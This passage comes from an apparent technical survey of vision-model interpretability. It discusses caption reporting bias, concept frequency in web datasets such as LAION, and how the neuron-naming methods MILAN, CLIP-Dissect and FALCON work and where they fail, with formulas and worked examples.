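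COCO can be used to measure how often captions leave out objects, because annotators outlined objects in the same photographs that other people captioned. Misra and colleagues compared the outlines with the captions for 73 kinds of object. The kind left out most often appeared in captions only about half as often as in the photographs. Many of the omitted objects were small or medium-sized.

Their remedy is a network that makes two estimates for each word. One, $v$, is the probability that the concept is present in image $I$. The other, $r$, is the probability that a person would mention it, given that it is present or absent. Together they predict the caption:

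$$h(\text{mentioned}\mid I)=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}} r(\text{mentioned}\mid z,I)\,v(z\mid I)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.95 to the bananas in an image being yellow, and a probability of 0.1 to a caption saying so if they are. It then predicts the word "yellow" with a probability of about 0.1, so $v$ can be 0.95 while the prediction still fits the captions.

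On COCO's object labels, an ordinary caption-trained detector had a mean average precision of 63.7%. The presence estimate $v$ reached 66.8%, and a network trained on the true labels reached 76.3%, so $v$ closed about a quarter of the gap between the other two. The test covered only objects, so it doesn't show how well $v$ recovers colours that the captions leave out.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that the yellow banana is one of the easier cases. They argue that image-text models can learn "yellow" from objects whose colour people do mention and apply it to bananas, because yellow looks much the same on both. They expect more trouble with words such as "before", because what these words describe looks different from one context to another. A picture taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam.

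Researchers searched captions for words about position, number, negation and time, then read a sample of 100 matches of each type to estimate how many described something visible.

| Type of language | Share of LAION-2B captions | Share of COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| Position ("left of") | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| Number ("three") | 1.7% | 10.4% |
| Negation ("no", "not") | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Time ("before", "after") | 0.2% | 0.1% |

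Examples of position, negation, counting and time are rare in LAION captions, whereas the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of captions in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. CLIP models trained on LAION did poorly on these rarer concepts. They had to choose the right caption from four, so guessing would give 25%, and they scored between 26% and 31% on position and between 11% and 14% on negation, where they tended to ignore the word "not". They scored higher on counting, between 43% and 64%, but the pictures in that test originally came from LAION, the models' training data. Across 32 models of various sizes, more data and larger networks did not improve scores on position or time, and helped very little on negation and somewhat on counting.

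Caption writers rarely use negation or refer to time unless asked. With COCO's original instructions, 2 out of 100 new captions contained a negation and 2 referred to time. When Kamath and colleagues asked for both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. The gaps therefore come from habit, and a larger collection of captions written in the usual way will have the same gaps. An explanation based on captions is unreliable if the classifier uses the number of wheels on a vehicle or the absence of people from a street.

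Alt-text often serves to identify the product or place in a picture, so it probably names products and places more often than it describes parts and textures. Flickr users tend to write about the occasion. The largest count of concepts in web captions shows how unevenly concepts are spread, but it does not compare products and places with parts and textures.

### Counting concepts in web datasets

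In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five web datasets, the largest being LAION-400M. They took the concepts from 27 datasets for testing image-text models. Most are class names, such as "tench" and "abbey", or nouns from test captions.

They counted a concept in the captions by reducing words to their dictionary forms and indexing the captions in which each word occurs. For a concept of several words, they looked for captions containing all of them. They counted it in the images with RAM++, a model that tags pictures from a given list, using a short description of each concept by GPT-4. They set a high threshold, preferring to miss some pictures rather than count wrong ones. Their main measure is the number of pairs in which both the caption and the image contain the concept.

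More than two thirds of the concepts were almost negligibly rare relative to the size of the datasets. Many of the rarest are particular species of bird or models of aircraft, but others include "ladle", "letter opener" and "eel". Ladles are common in kitchens, so they may be in many of the pictures without anyone having named them, or RAM++ may have missed them.

Switching to another web dataset is unlikely to help much with rare concepts, because the same concepts tend to be rare across web datasets. Concept counts in pairs of datasets had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, even though the collectors used very different filters.

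Udandarao and colleagues also measured how often a caption and its image are misaligned, meaning that none of the 4,029 concepts appears in both. They found that 36.5% of pairs were misaligned in YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs, about 17% in both Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M, and 5.3% in LAION-400M. They checked 200 pairs from each dataset by hand and got similar figures: 40.5% for YFCC-15M, 18.0% and 14.5% for the two Conceptual sets, and 7.0% for LAION-400M. LAION-400M probably has the lowest rate because its creators had already used CLIP to remove poorly matched pairs.

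Captions can be incomplete even when this figure is low. A pair needs only one shared concept to count as aligned, so a caption that mentions the dog but leaves out the sofa, the window and the ladle still qualifies. The measure therefore detects irrelevant captions but reveals little about reporting bias.

### How frequency affects what a model learns

Next, they compared each concept's count with how well CLIP models recognised it. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count:

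$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}(\text{number of matched pairs})$$

Each further gain of $b$ percentage points therefore takes ten times as many examples. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models with the same architecture (ViT-B/16) trained on three of the datasets.

| Training data | No pairs found | 1–10 pairs | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
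| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

The trend held after they removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images, and again for models trained on synthetic data. The table supports a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, which says that frequency "determines" performance. The LAION model was more accurate on concepts with no matched pairs than the Conceptual Captions model was on concepts with thousands, so the total amount of training data also matters. Some of the zero counts must also be errors, as Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge. A low count is therefore a reason to check whether the model has learned a concept, but it doesn't prove that it hasn't.

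They also collected new photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts. A large CLIP model trained on LAION-400M (ViT-L/14) classified 46.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 72.7% on ImageNet. One of the best models, trained on more carefully filtered data, scored 71.9% and 83.4%. Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since two species of finch are hard to tell apart however many examples the training data contains.

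For models trained on the two Conceptual datasets, accuracy dipped slightly for the most common words. Many of these words have several meanings, such as "watch", "bear", "fly" and "bar", or cover a wide range of things, such as "dog". If one appears in an explanation, the reader may not know which meaning the model's score reflects.

Two papers from 2025 extend the analysis to combinations of concepts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests models on photographs of objects that never occur together in the training data, although each occurs without the others. The counts of the separate objects still predict how well a model does. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) looks at how often concepts appear together compared with what chance would produce:

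$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

In synthetic images that each combined an ImageNet object with something else, CLIP's accuracy at naming the object correlated with this quantity at 0.99, with a gap of 18 percentage points. A model may therefore recognize both "dog" and "corn field" and still be less reliable when a dog stands in a corn field. Such unusual combinations help show which of the two a classifier depends on, so errors in the concept scores are especially harmful there.

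### How an explanation loses a concept

Suppose a scene classifier recognises kitchens partly by their ladles. An explanation based on captions can fail to show this if the vocabulary lacks the word "ladle", the probe images contain no ladles, or the image-text model has not learned what a ladle looks like.

When a word is missing from a model's vocabulary, other words take its place. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) measures how often a concept-based version of CLIP gives the same answer as CLIP itself. They agreed on 69% of images with 250 randomly chosen concepts, 89% with 1,000, and 93% with all 4,751. Cutting the full list to 3,000 lowered agreement by only a third of a percentage point. He et al. removed every food word from the vocabulary of a model that recognises 101 dishes. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 86.3%, which is still high for a model that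 can explain its answers only in words unrelated to food. High agreement or accuracy therefore doesn't show that the vocabulary contains the right words.

Adding "ladle" to the list of concepts doesn't help if none of the probe images contain a ladle, and captions make this harder to check. Searching the captions for "ladle" finds only the images where someone chose to mention one, so a researcher who finds none can't tell whether the images lack ladles or the captions leave them out. Looking through a sample of kitchen images would show which is true.

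The remaining possibility is that the image-text model scores the pictures badly, even though the word and the pictures are both present. It might give every kitchen utensil a high score for "ladle", and the explanation would then attribute the effect of spoons and whisks to ladles. It might also give real ladles low scores, and the explanation would then leave them out. Adding words or probe images would not correct either error. A direct test is to collect pictures of ladles and similar utensils, have people label them, and check whether the model's scores separate the two. People have to do the labelling because a model that confuses ladles with spoons would make the same mistake in the test set.

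## Describing neurons in open language: MILAN and CLIP-Dissect

Network Dissection can name a neuron only with a concept labelled in Broden. Two methods from 2022 loosen this limit. MILAN writes a new phrase for each neuron, using a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of what activates neurons. CLIP-Dissect still picks a name from a list, but the list can be any set of words and the probe images can be any pictures, because CLIP can score how well each image matches each word.

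### Captions written for neurons

A caption in COCO or Conceptual Captions describes the scene in one picture, but a neuron's name has to describe what several pictures have in common, often in only a small part of each. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron in a scene classifier that is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone. An ordinary caption might mention the animal and the field, but it wouldn't show that the neuron had responded to the grass near the animal.

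They therefore collected their own captioned dataset, MILANNOTATIONS. For each neuron, they took the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where its activation was in the top 1%. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a sentence about what the highlighted regions showed. The dataset has about 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 neurons from seven networks. Four of the networks are classifiers (an AlexNet and a ResNet-152 for each of ImageNet and Places365), two are versions of the image generator BigGAN, and one is DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet images without their labels. Each description took about 30 seconds to write, so the whole set took around 500 hours, about a hundredth of the time that COCO's outlines took.

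The descriptions vary a lot. For one neuron in the ImageNet ResNet, the three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three could reasonably describe the same 15 pictures, but they would lead a reader to different conclusions about the network. Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's vectors for their words and is 1 for identical texts. Average agreement between workers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network.

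### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN uses two models trained on this dataset. One is a captioning model adapted to take 15 images with their highlighted regions instead of a single picture. It estimates $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would write the description $d$ for the set of regions $E$. The other model learns from the text alone and estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ for any neuron at all. The best description is the one with the highest pointwise mutual information:

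$$\mathrm{pmi}(d;E)=\log p(d\mid E)-\log p(d)$$

The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any neuron. Suppose people would write "animals" for 10% of neurons like the grass neuron and for 5% of all neurons, so the phrase is twice as likely as usual. If they would write "grass near animals" for only 1% of neurons like this one but for 0.01% of all neurons, that phrase is 100 times as likely as usual, so it scores higher.

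In practice this rule produces broken English, because common words such as "the" raise $p(d)$ and so lower a phrase's score. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply the second term by 0.2 and choose only among the 50 candidates that a search with the captioning model finds most probable. The smaller penalty also weakens the preference for specific phrases. With these made-up numbers, "animals" would now score higher than "grass near animals", since $0.10/0.05^{0.2}$ is about 0.18 and $0.01/0.0001^{0.2}$ is about 0.06. This may partly explain why MILAN's descriptions are often vague, a complaint that recurs in later work.

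### Transfer to new networks

MILAN needs to describe neurons outside its training data, since people have already described the ones in it. Hernandez and colleagues first trained it on six of the seven networks and tested it on the remaining one, using each of the four classifiers in turn as the test network. Its BERTScore against the human descriptions was between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. Without the mutual-information rule, the captioning model scored 0.27 to 0.34, so the rule helps, but most of the advantage over Network Dissection comes from the captions.

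They then made the training and test networks differ in a particular way.

| Source of training neurons | Source of test neurons | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | Image generators | 0.34 |
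| Image generators | Classifiers | 0.27 |

All seven scores are above those of Network Dissection, though the test neurons are not the same. Scores also depend on the direction of transfer. For the first two rows, the reason could be the amount of training data, because the dataset has about 7,800 ResNet neurons and only 2,500 from AlexNet. Every network in the table was trained on either ImageNet or Places365, so the results give no evidence about networks trained on x-rays or satellite pictures.

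MILAN's scores are higher than the agreement between the human workers. This doesn't mean that it describes neurons better than people do, because a model that sticks to typical wording can be closer to the average description than any individual worker is. Across all these tests, MILAN used about 1,000 different words and averaged 2.7 words per description, while the workers used 4,600 and averaged 4.5. MILAN has no fixed list of labels, but in practice its vocabulary is limited by its training captions. It can also describe unfamiliar things incorrectly. It wrote "noodle dishes" for a neuron that people connected with yellow and green animals, food and instruments, and "similar color patterns" for one that responded to sea life.

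The descriptions can still be good enough to act on. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of ten classes, half of them with the correct class name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 69.9% on normal test pictures but 58.8% on ones with a random class name in the corner. Of the 1,024 neurons they examined with MILAN, 300 had descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter". Removing 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, but they had used those same pictures to decide how many neurons to remove. When they chose the number without them, the gain was 3.1 points. Removing neurons regardless of their descriptions gained less than one point, so the descriptions did help identify neurons that mattered.

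### Any list of words and any images

Extending MILAN to a new kind of image would mean paying people to describe more neurons. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoid this by relying on CLIP, which can already score any word against any picture. Their usual word list is the 20,000 most common English words. The usual probe images are the ImageNet validation pictures, sometimes together with Broden's, and the method ignores any labels they have. It works in three steps:

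1. CLIP turns every probe image and every word into an embedding. The inner products of these embeddings fill a matrix $P$, with one row per image and one column per word.
2. The network under study processes the same images. For each image, the method averages the neuron's activation over all locations, which gives one number.
3. The method compares the neuron's list of activations with each column of $P$ and names the neuron after the word whose column matches best.

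The first step doesn't involve the network under study, so researchers can reuse the matrix for every neuron. Oikarinen and Weng named all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes. On the same hardware, MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours.

### Why the obvious way of matching fails

The simplest way to compare a neuron with a word is to take the cosine similarity between the neuron's activations and the word's column. This can go wrong, as in an invented example with four images, three words and a neuron that responds to stripes.

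| Image | Activation | "stripes" | "sailing" | "picture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 8 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Striped tent | 6 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Bowl of soup | 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Laptop | 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| **Cosine with the activations** | | **0.92** | **0.97** | **0.79** |

Cosine similarity depends on the proportions within a column, not on how large the numbers are. It selects "sailing", which fits neither the zebra nor the tent, because "sailing" fits the soup and the laptop even worse, so its scores fall in roughly the same proportion as the activations. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity generally gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron, and a real probe dataset has tens of thousands of those.

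Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, is a version of MILAN's rule that needs no training. It first turns each row of the matrix into probabilities. The probability of word $t$ for image $x$ is

$$p(t\mid x)=\frac{\exp(10\,P_{x,t})}{\sum_{s}\exp(10\,P_{x,s})}$$

where the sum runs over all the words, so words compete to describe each image. Next, the method gives each image a membership $m_x$, the probability that it belongs to the set of images that represent the neuron's concept. Membership falls steadily from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the 100th, and is zero for all the others. The score for the word is

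$$\sum_x \log\bigl(1-m_x+m_x\,p(t\mid x)\bigr)-\log p(t)$$

An image with zero membership contributes $\log 1=0$, so thousands of weakly activating images no longer have any effect. If a word doesn't fit an image at all, the value inside the logarithm is $1-m_x$, which is 0.002 for the top image (membership 0.998) and 0.03 for the 100th (membership 0.97). A mismatch near the top therefore lowers the score more, even though the memberships are close, but no single image can rule a word out completely. The last term, $p(t)$, measures how well the word fits the layer's neurons in general. It is the product inside the first term's logarithm, averaged over those neurons.

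In the example, the probabilities for the zebra are 0.45 for "stripes", 0.06 for "sailing" and 0.49 for "picture". For the tent they are 0.40, 0.06 and 0.54. With memberships of 0.998 for the zebra and 0.97 for the tent, the product for "stripes" is

$$(0.002+0.998\times0.45)\times(0.03+0.97\times0.40)\approx0.19$$

The same calculation gives 0.0055 for "sailing" and 0.27 for "picture". "Sailing" now has a very low value, but "picture" has the highest because it fits every image. Suppose the layer has one other neuron, which responds to the soup and the laptop. The averages over both neurons are 0.11 for "stripes", 0.0045 for "sailing" and 0.44 for "picture". Dividing the first neuron's products by these averages gives about 1.7, 1.2 and 0.6, so "stripes" now scores highest. Because of this division, a neuron's name depends partly on the rest of its layer. If most of the layer responded to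 stripes, the word would lose its advantage.

Oikarinen and Weng compared the measures on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each output neuron's activation is the score for one class, so its correct name is known. With the 1,000 class names as the word list and the ImageNet validation images as probes, cosine similarity gave the correct name for 15.9% of these neurons and SoftWPMI for 95.0%.

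### Changing the words and the images separately

CLIP-Dissect takes words and images as separate inputs, so researchers can change one and keep the other fixed. By contrast, replacing ADE20K with Pascal, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, changes the images and the labels together. Oikarinen and Weng again named the 1,000 output neurons, then measured how close each name was to the true class name by taking the cosine similarity of their sentence-encoder embeddings.

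| Probe images | Word list | Similarity to the true name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Broden concepts | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common words | 0.37 |
| Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.39 |
| ImageNet and Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.52 |

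For comparison, Network Dissection scored 0.30 and MILAN 0.28.

With the images fixed, a longer list of common words improves the names, even though most of the extra words must be wrong for any given neuron. But the improvement from 3,000 words to 20,000 is much smaller than the jump to 0.97 with the class names. Many ImageNet classes are kinds of animal or have multi-word names, such as "great white heron", which a list of common single words can't contain. The list of class names includes every correct answer, and it also leaves out thousands of wrong ones. Adding the class names to the 20,000 common words would separate these two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

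The choice of images also matters when the words are fixed. Using CIFAR-100, which has tiny pictures in 100 classes, instead of ImageNet lowers the similarity from 0.53 to 0.37. Low resolution can't fully explain the drop, because Broden's larger pictures do little better. Adding Broden to ImageNet makes almost no difference, probably because each neuron's top 100 images still come mostly from ImageNet.

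The choice of images matters more when the word list is good. With the class names as the word list, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 46.2% of the neurons using CIFAR-100 images, 70.5% using Broden and 95.0% using ImageNet. The ImageNet result reflects nearly ideal conditions, since the probe images show exactly the classes that the network learned to recognise. Someone examining a network with unknown training data would not have such images.

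Oikarinen and Weng also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection using the same words and images, both taken from Broden. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, they used each method to name the 267 output neurons whose class names appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect was right for 58% of them and Network Dissection for 44%, although only Network Dissection had access to Broden's labels. However, the test may put Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because that method was designed for neurons that produce a map of locations, and an output neuron produces a single number for the whole image.

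### Naming concepts that the images don't contain

CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds. With CIFAR-100 as the probe dataset, CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed for 46 of the 118 output neurons that detect dog breeds (39%) and the correct species for 22 of the 59 that detect birds (37%). Network Dissection couldn't do this without labelled dogs and birds. Both rates are not far below the 46% CLIP-Dissect achieved across all classes with the same probe images.

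In one case, CLIP-Dissect correctly named the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This probably worked because the two networks treat many of the same things as similar. The classifier's heron neuron gives every picture some score, and a grey animal in water or one with a long neck will probably score higher than a cup or a bus. CLIP is likely to rank the same pictures above the others for the word "heron". The word can describe these pictures poorly, as long as it fits them better than competing words do, relative to how well each word fits the pictures that other neurons score highly.

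This is an advantage over methods that need labelled examples, but the method can only produce the name "great white heron" if someone has put it on the word list. The method is also wrong for about six in ten of these neurons, and you can't tell which ones from the pictures. A researcher who checked the result by looking at the most activating images would see dolphins and dinosaurs, and would probably reject the correct name.

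The result may also depend on the neurons being output neurons. Training pushes each output neuron to separate one class from 999 others, so even its scores for unrelated pictures reflect how much they resemble that class. Neurons in the hidden layers, between the input and the output, have no assigned class. A hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and its top pictures would then resemble different things. Oikarinen and Weng report no equivalent test for hidden neurons, which would be hard to design because nobody knows the neurons' correct names.

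### Hidden neurons

People most need help describing hidden neurons, because the names of output neurons are already known. CLIP-Dissect will probably do worse on hidden neurons, partly because Oikarinen and Weng compared similarity measures and tuned some of the settings on output neurons. The method also averages a neuron's activation over the whole image, which discards information about where the neuron was active. MILAN and Network Dissection use that information.

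The effect of losing location information is visible in the early layers, where neurons respond to colours and textures. CLIP-Dissect named one neuron "underwater" though it probably responds to blue, and another "zebra" though it probably responds to stripes. It did not detect that a third neuron was active on white backgrounds. CLIP learned from captions, and a person captioning a picture of a zebra writes "zebra" rather than "stripes", so CLIP's scores may be biased towards whole objects and scenes.

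Oikarinen and Weng used human ratings to judge the names of hidden neurons. Two evaluators looked at 500 random neurons from five layers of two networks. For each neuron, they saw the ten most activating images and said whether the name matched them. Oikarinen and Weng report that the names were a good match for 65.5% of neurons, but this figure is an average score in which "yes" counts as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. It could also result if a third of the neurons got "yes" and nearly all the rest got "maybe". Scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.82 across layers and were highest in the first. In a later, larger study, crowdworkers rated the names 3.57 out of 5 on average. Names picked at random from the word list got 2.61, which is surprisingly high and suggests that people are generous when they rate how well a name fits a set of pictures.

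Ratings of this kind also leave out most of what a neuron does. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that such ratings measure only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. If a neuron is active only on cats and dogs, the name "animal" gets a perfect score even though it is too broad. Raters would have to see pictures of bears and flamingos that don't activate the neuron to find the mistake. The original paper also has a sign that names can be too narrow. Its names fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but many pictures in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to them.

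A fairer test compares the name with the neuron's activation on every image. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, did this for a late hidden layer of a ResNet-50, using the image-text model SigLIP to estimate which ImageNet pictures contain each named concept. The average correlation between concept and activation was 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN, where 1 would be a perfect match. SigLIP is similar to CLIP and might favour names that CLIP chose, but CLIP-Dissect still scored between 0.15 and 0.18 when crowdworkers, who did not evaluate MILAN, marked the concepts instead. CLIP-Dissect's names are better than those from the other two methods, but they account for only a small part of what these neurons do.

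A single word may be too simple to describe many neurons, whichever method chooses it. Oikarinen and Weng's later method, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts "dog" and two parts "cat". These descriptions reached a correlation of about 0.4 in the second-to-last layer, roughly twice that of earlier methods. The method also did best when limited to one concept, so part of the gain comes from fitting the whole range of activations and not just the highest ones.

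Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, tested CLIP-Dissect's names against new pictures. They applied it to 64 hidden neurons in a classifier of ten kinds of scene, and it gave them only 22 different names. For each name they downloaded pictures from Google Images, and they accepted the name if at least 80% of those pictures activated the neuron. Only eight neurons passed, with five names between them. With their own method, which uses ADE20K's object labels and a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia, 20 neurons passed, with 19 names between them. Hand-made labels can evidently still be an advantage when they suit the classifier, as ADE20K's labels suit a network trained on its scenes. Later work tests CLIP-Dissect by resampling the probe images and by generating new ones.

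### Names for neurons that have none

CLIP-Dissect always returns the best word on its list, even if no word fits. Some results are hard to interpret as visual concepts, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", which *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* reports as names for neurons in an ImageNet classifier. Sun and colleagues used a check against images to remove terms like "play" from their captions, but a list of common English words has had no such check.

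Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, measured how often such names appear by chance. They studied a network trained on video from a camera worn by one young child, paired with transcripts of the parents' speech. They used CLIP-Dissect to name the network's neurons from a list of 30,427 words, and the names included almost half of the 200 object classes in a collection of product-style photographs. Some of these objects, such as "rug", never came up in the transcripts. But when they replaced the network's convolutional weights with random numbers, about 28% of the classes still appeared among the names. More than half of the classes found in the trained network could therefore be chance matches.

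Ke and colleagues then tested the names by using the neurons as detectors. From each set of four pictures, they chose the one that most activated the neuron named after the target object. For objects absent from the transcripts, this method picked the correct picture 77% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The pictures came from the same collection as the probe images, which makes the test easier, but the result is much stronger evidence than the names alone.

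Another safeguard is to leave some neurons unnamed. Oikarinen and Weng suggest accepting a name only if its SoftWPMI score is above 0.16. In their ratings, names above this level averaged 0.75 and those below it 0.53. With this cutoff, 70% of the neurons in their scene classifier and 78% in their ImageNet classifier had an acceptable name. They chose the cutoff using the same ratings, so it would need testing on new neurons. It also shares a weakness of the ratings, which considered only the top ten images.

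A low score can also mean that the right word is missing from the list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a language model to propose new words. The method starts with ImageNet class names that suit the neuron. The language model receives these names with their scores and proposes another concept. An image generator then makes five pictures of that concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept based on the best three. For one neuron, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search ended with "weightlifting".

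On average, the winning name came from the language model rather than the starting list for 25% of neurons. This suggests that a fixed list often lacks the best word, although the starting list had only 1,000 names, far fewer than CLIP-Dissect normally uses. LINE can also miss concepts. If the generator can't draw a concept, the neuron won't respond to the pictures and the correct name will get a low score. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect this to be a problem for medical and satellite images. The search can also start too far from the answer. For a neuron connected with graduation clothes, none of the ImageNet names led the language model towards the right idea.

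## FALCON: finding web captions that fit what a feature responds to

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced FALCON (Automatic Feature Explanation using Contrasting Concepts) in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*. FALCON searches LAION-400M for web captions that fit the images a neuron responds to, then removes words that also fit similar images the neuron doesn't respond to. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, it doesn't need someone to supply a word list, and unlike MILAN, it doesn't need people to describe neurons.

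A feature here is one number in the vector that a network produces for an image just before classification. Kalibhat and colleagues mostly studied self-supervised networks, which learn from ImageNet pictures without class labels. Adding one layer that converts the features to class scores turns such a network into a classifier.

### From images to a ranked list of words

FALCON works in five steps:

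1. The network processes the ImageNet validation images. FALCON scales each image's vector to length 1 and selects the images in which the feature exceeds a high threshold. It needs more than ten of them.
2. Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of an image with the most influence on a feature, shows where to crop each image.
3. CLIP compares each crop with the captions in LAION-400M, and FALCON keeps the five closest.
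4. FALCON extracts the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases from these captions. It drops words with digits in them and general words such as "photo" and "background".
5. It ranks the remaining words and phrases by Word Score.

Let $C^w_{q,p}$ be the cosine similarity between crop $q$ and its $p$-th caption if the caption contains the word $w$, and zero if it doesn't. For $n$ crops, the score is

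$$\text{Word Score}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\max_p C^w_{q,p}$$

Each crop therefore contributes the highest similarity among its captions that contain the word. Here is an invented example with three crops, all showing ladles, and two captions per crop instead of five.

| Crop | Closest caption | Second-closest caption |
|---|---|---|
| Ladle on a hook | "stainless steel soup ladle" (0.36) | "steel kitchen spoon" (0.33) |
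| Ladle in a pot | "wooden ladle in a pot" (0.34) | "pot of soup" (0.32) |
| Ladle on a table | "serving spoon with long handle" (0.33) | "silver soup spoon" (0.30) |

The scores for three of the words are

$$\text{soup}: \frac{0.36+0.32+0.30}{3}\approx0.33$$

$$\text{ladle}: \frac{0.36+0.34+0}{3}\approx0.23$$

$$\text{spoon}: \frac{0.33+0+0.33}{3}=0.22$$

"Soup" ranks first, although at most one of the crops shows soup. Each word gets the similarity score of its whole caption, so "soup" gets 0.36 from a caption that fits the first crop because of the ladle. CLIP-Dissect avoids this problem by comparing each word with the image separately.

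The similarities of retrieved captions are usually close together, so a word's score mainly depends on how many crops it turns up for. Kalibhat and colleagues keep words that score at least 0.08. With 11 crops and similarities around 0.33, a word has to turn up for at least three crops to pass.

LAION-400M also contains duplicates, because its creators removed a pair only if both its web address and its text matched those of an earlier pair, as Schuhmann (2021) explains in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*. Several of the five captions may therefore be copies of one sentence. Copies don't raise a word's score, since only the best caption counts, but they leave less room for other words.

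### The contrast step

A word can fit all the activating images without being what the feature responds to. To find such words, FALCON looks for images that resemble the activating ones in every other feature but have a low value for this one. If $h_{j,i}$ is the value of feature $i$ for image $j$, $h_{j,-i}$ is the rest of that image's vector, and $\mu$ is the average of these remaining values over the activating images, a contrast image must satisfy

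$$h_{j,i}<\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad h_{j,-i}\cdot\mu\ge 0.7$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the feature's average over the whole probe dataset. FALCON retrieves captions for the contrast images, extracts their words in the same way, and deletes those words from the feature's list.

Kalibhat and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that responds to Komondors, large white dogs whose coats hang in cords. The feature comes from a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method.

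| Word | Word Score | After the contrast step |
|---|---|---|
| white | 0.37 | removed |
| dog | 0.30 | removed |
| shaggy | 0.29 | kept |
| coat | 0.26 | kept |
| komondor | 0.20 | kept |
| corded | 0.16 | kept |

The two highest-scoring words would describe any white dog, and both also appeared for the contrast images. The four remaining words are more specific to this feature. In another example, the contrast images showed similar vehicles, and the remaining words were "ambulance" and "side".

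FALCON crops the activating images but not the contrast images, which makes some words harder to remove. If a dog's collar fills a crop, the captions matched to that crop may well mention it. Captions matched to a whole photograph of a dog seldom would, so "collar" could stay on the list even if the dogs in the contrast images wear collars too.

### What the probe dataset has to contain

The Komondor example works because ImageNet has so many other dogs. ADE20K has very few, so FALCON might find no suitable contrast images there and leave "dog" on the list. If the only other dogs were black, FALCON would probably remove "dog" and keep "white". With enough long-haired white sheepdogs, it might also remove "shaggy" and "coat". A Komondor with its coat cut short might activate the feature only weakly, and FALCON could then remove "komondor" too. The list would change with the images in the dataset,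 even though the feature and the network stayed the same.

A reader who sees only the final list can't tell whether a word stayed because the feature depends on it or because it was never tested against a contrast image. For one group of mushroom features, Kalibhat and colleagues found no images that met the conditions for a contrast image, so they removed no words. Their figures show the contrast images next to the words, so readers can check.

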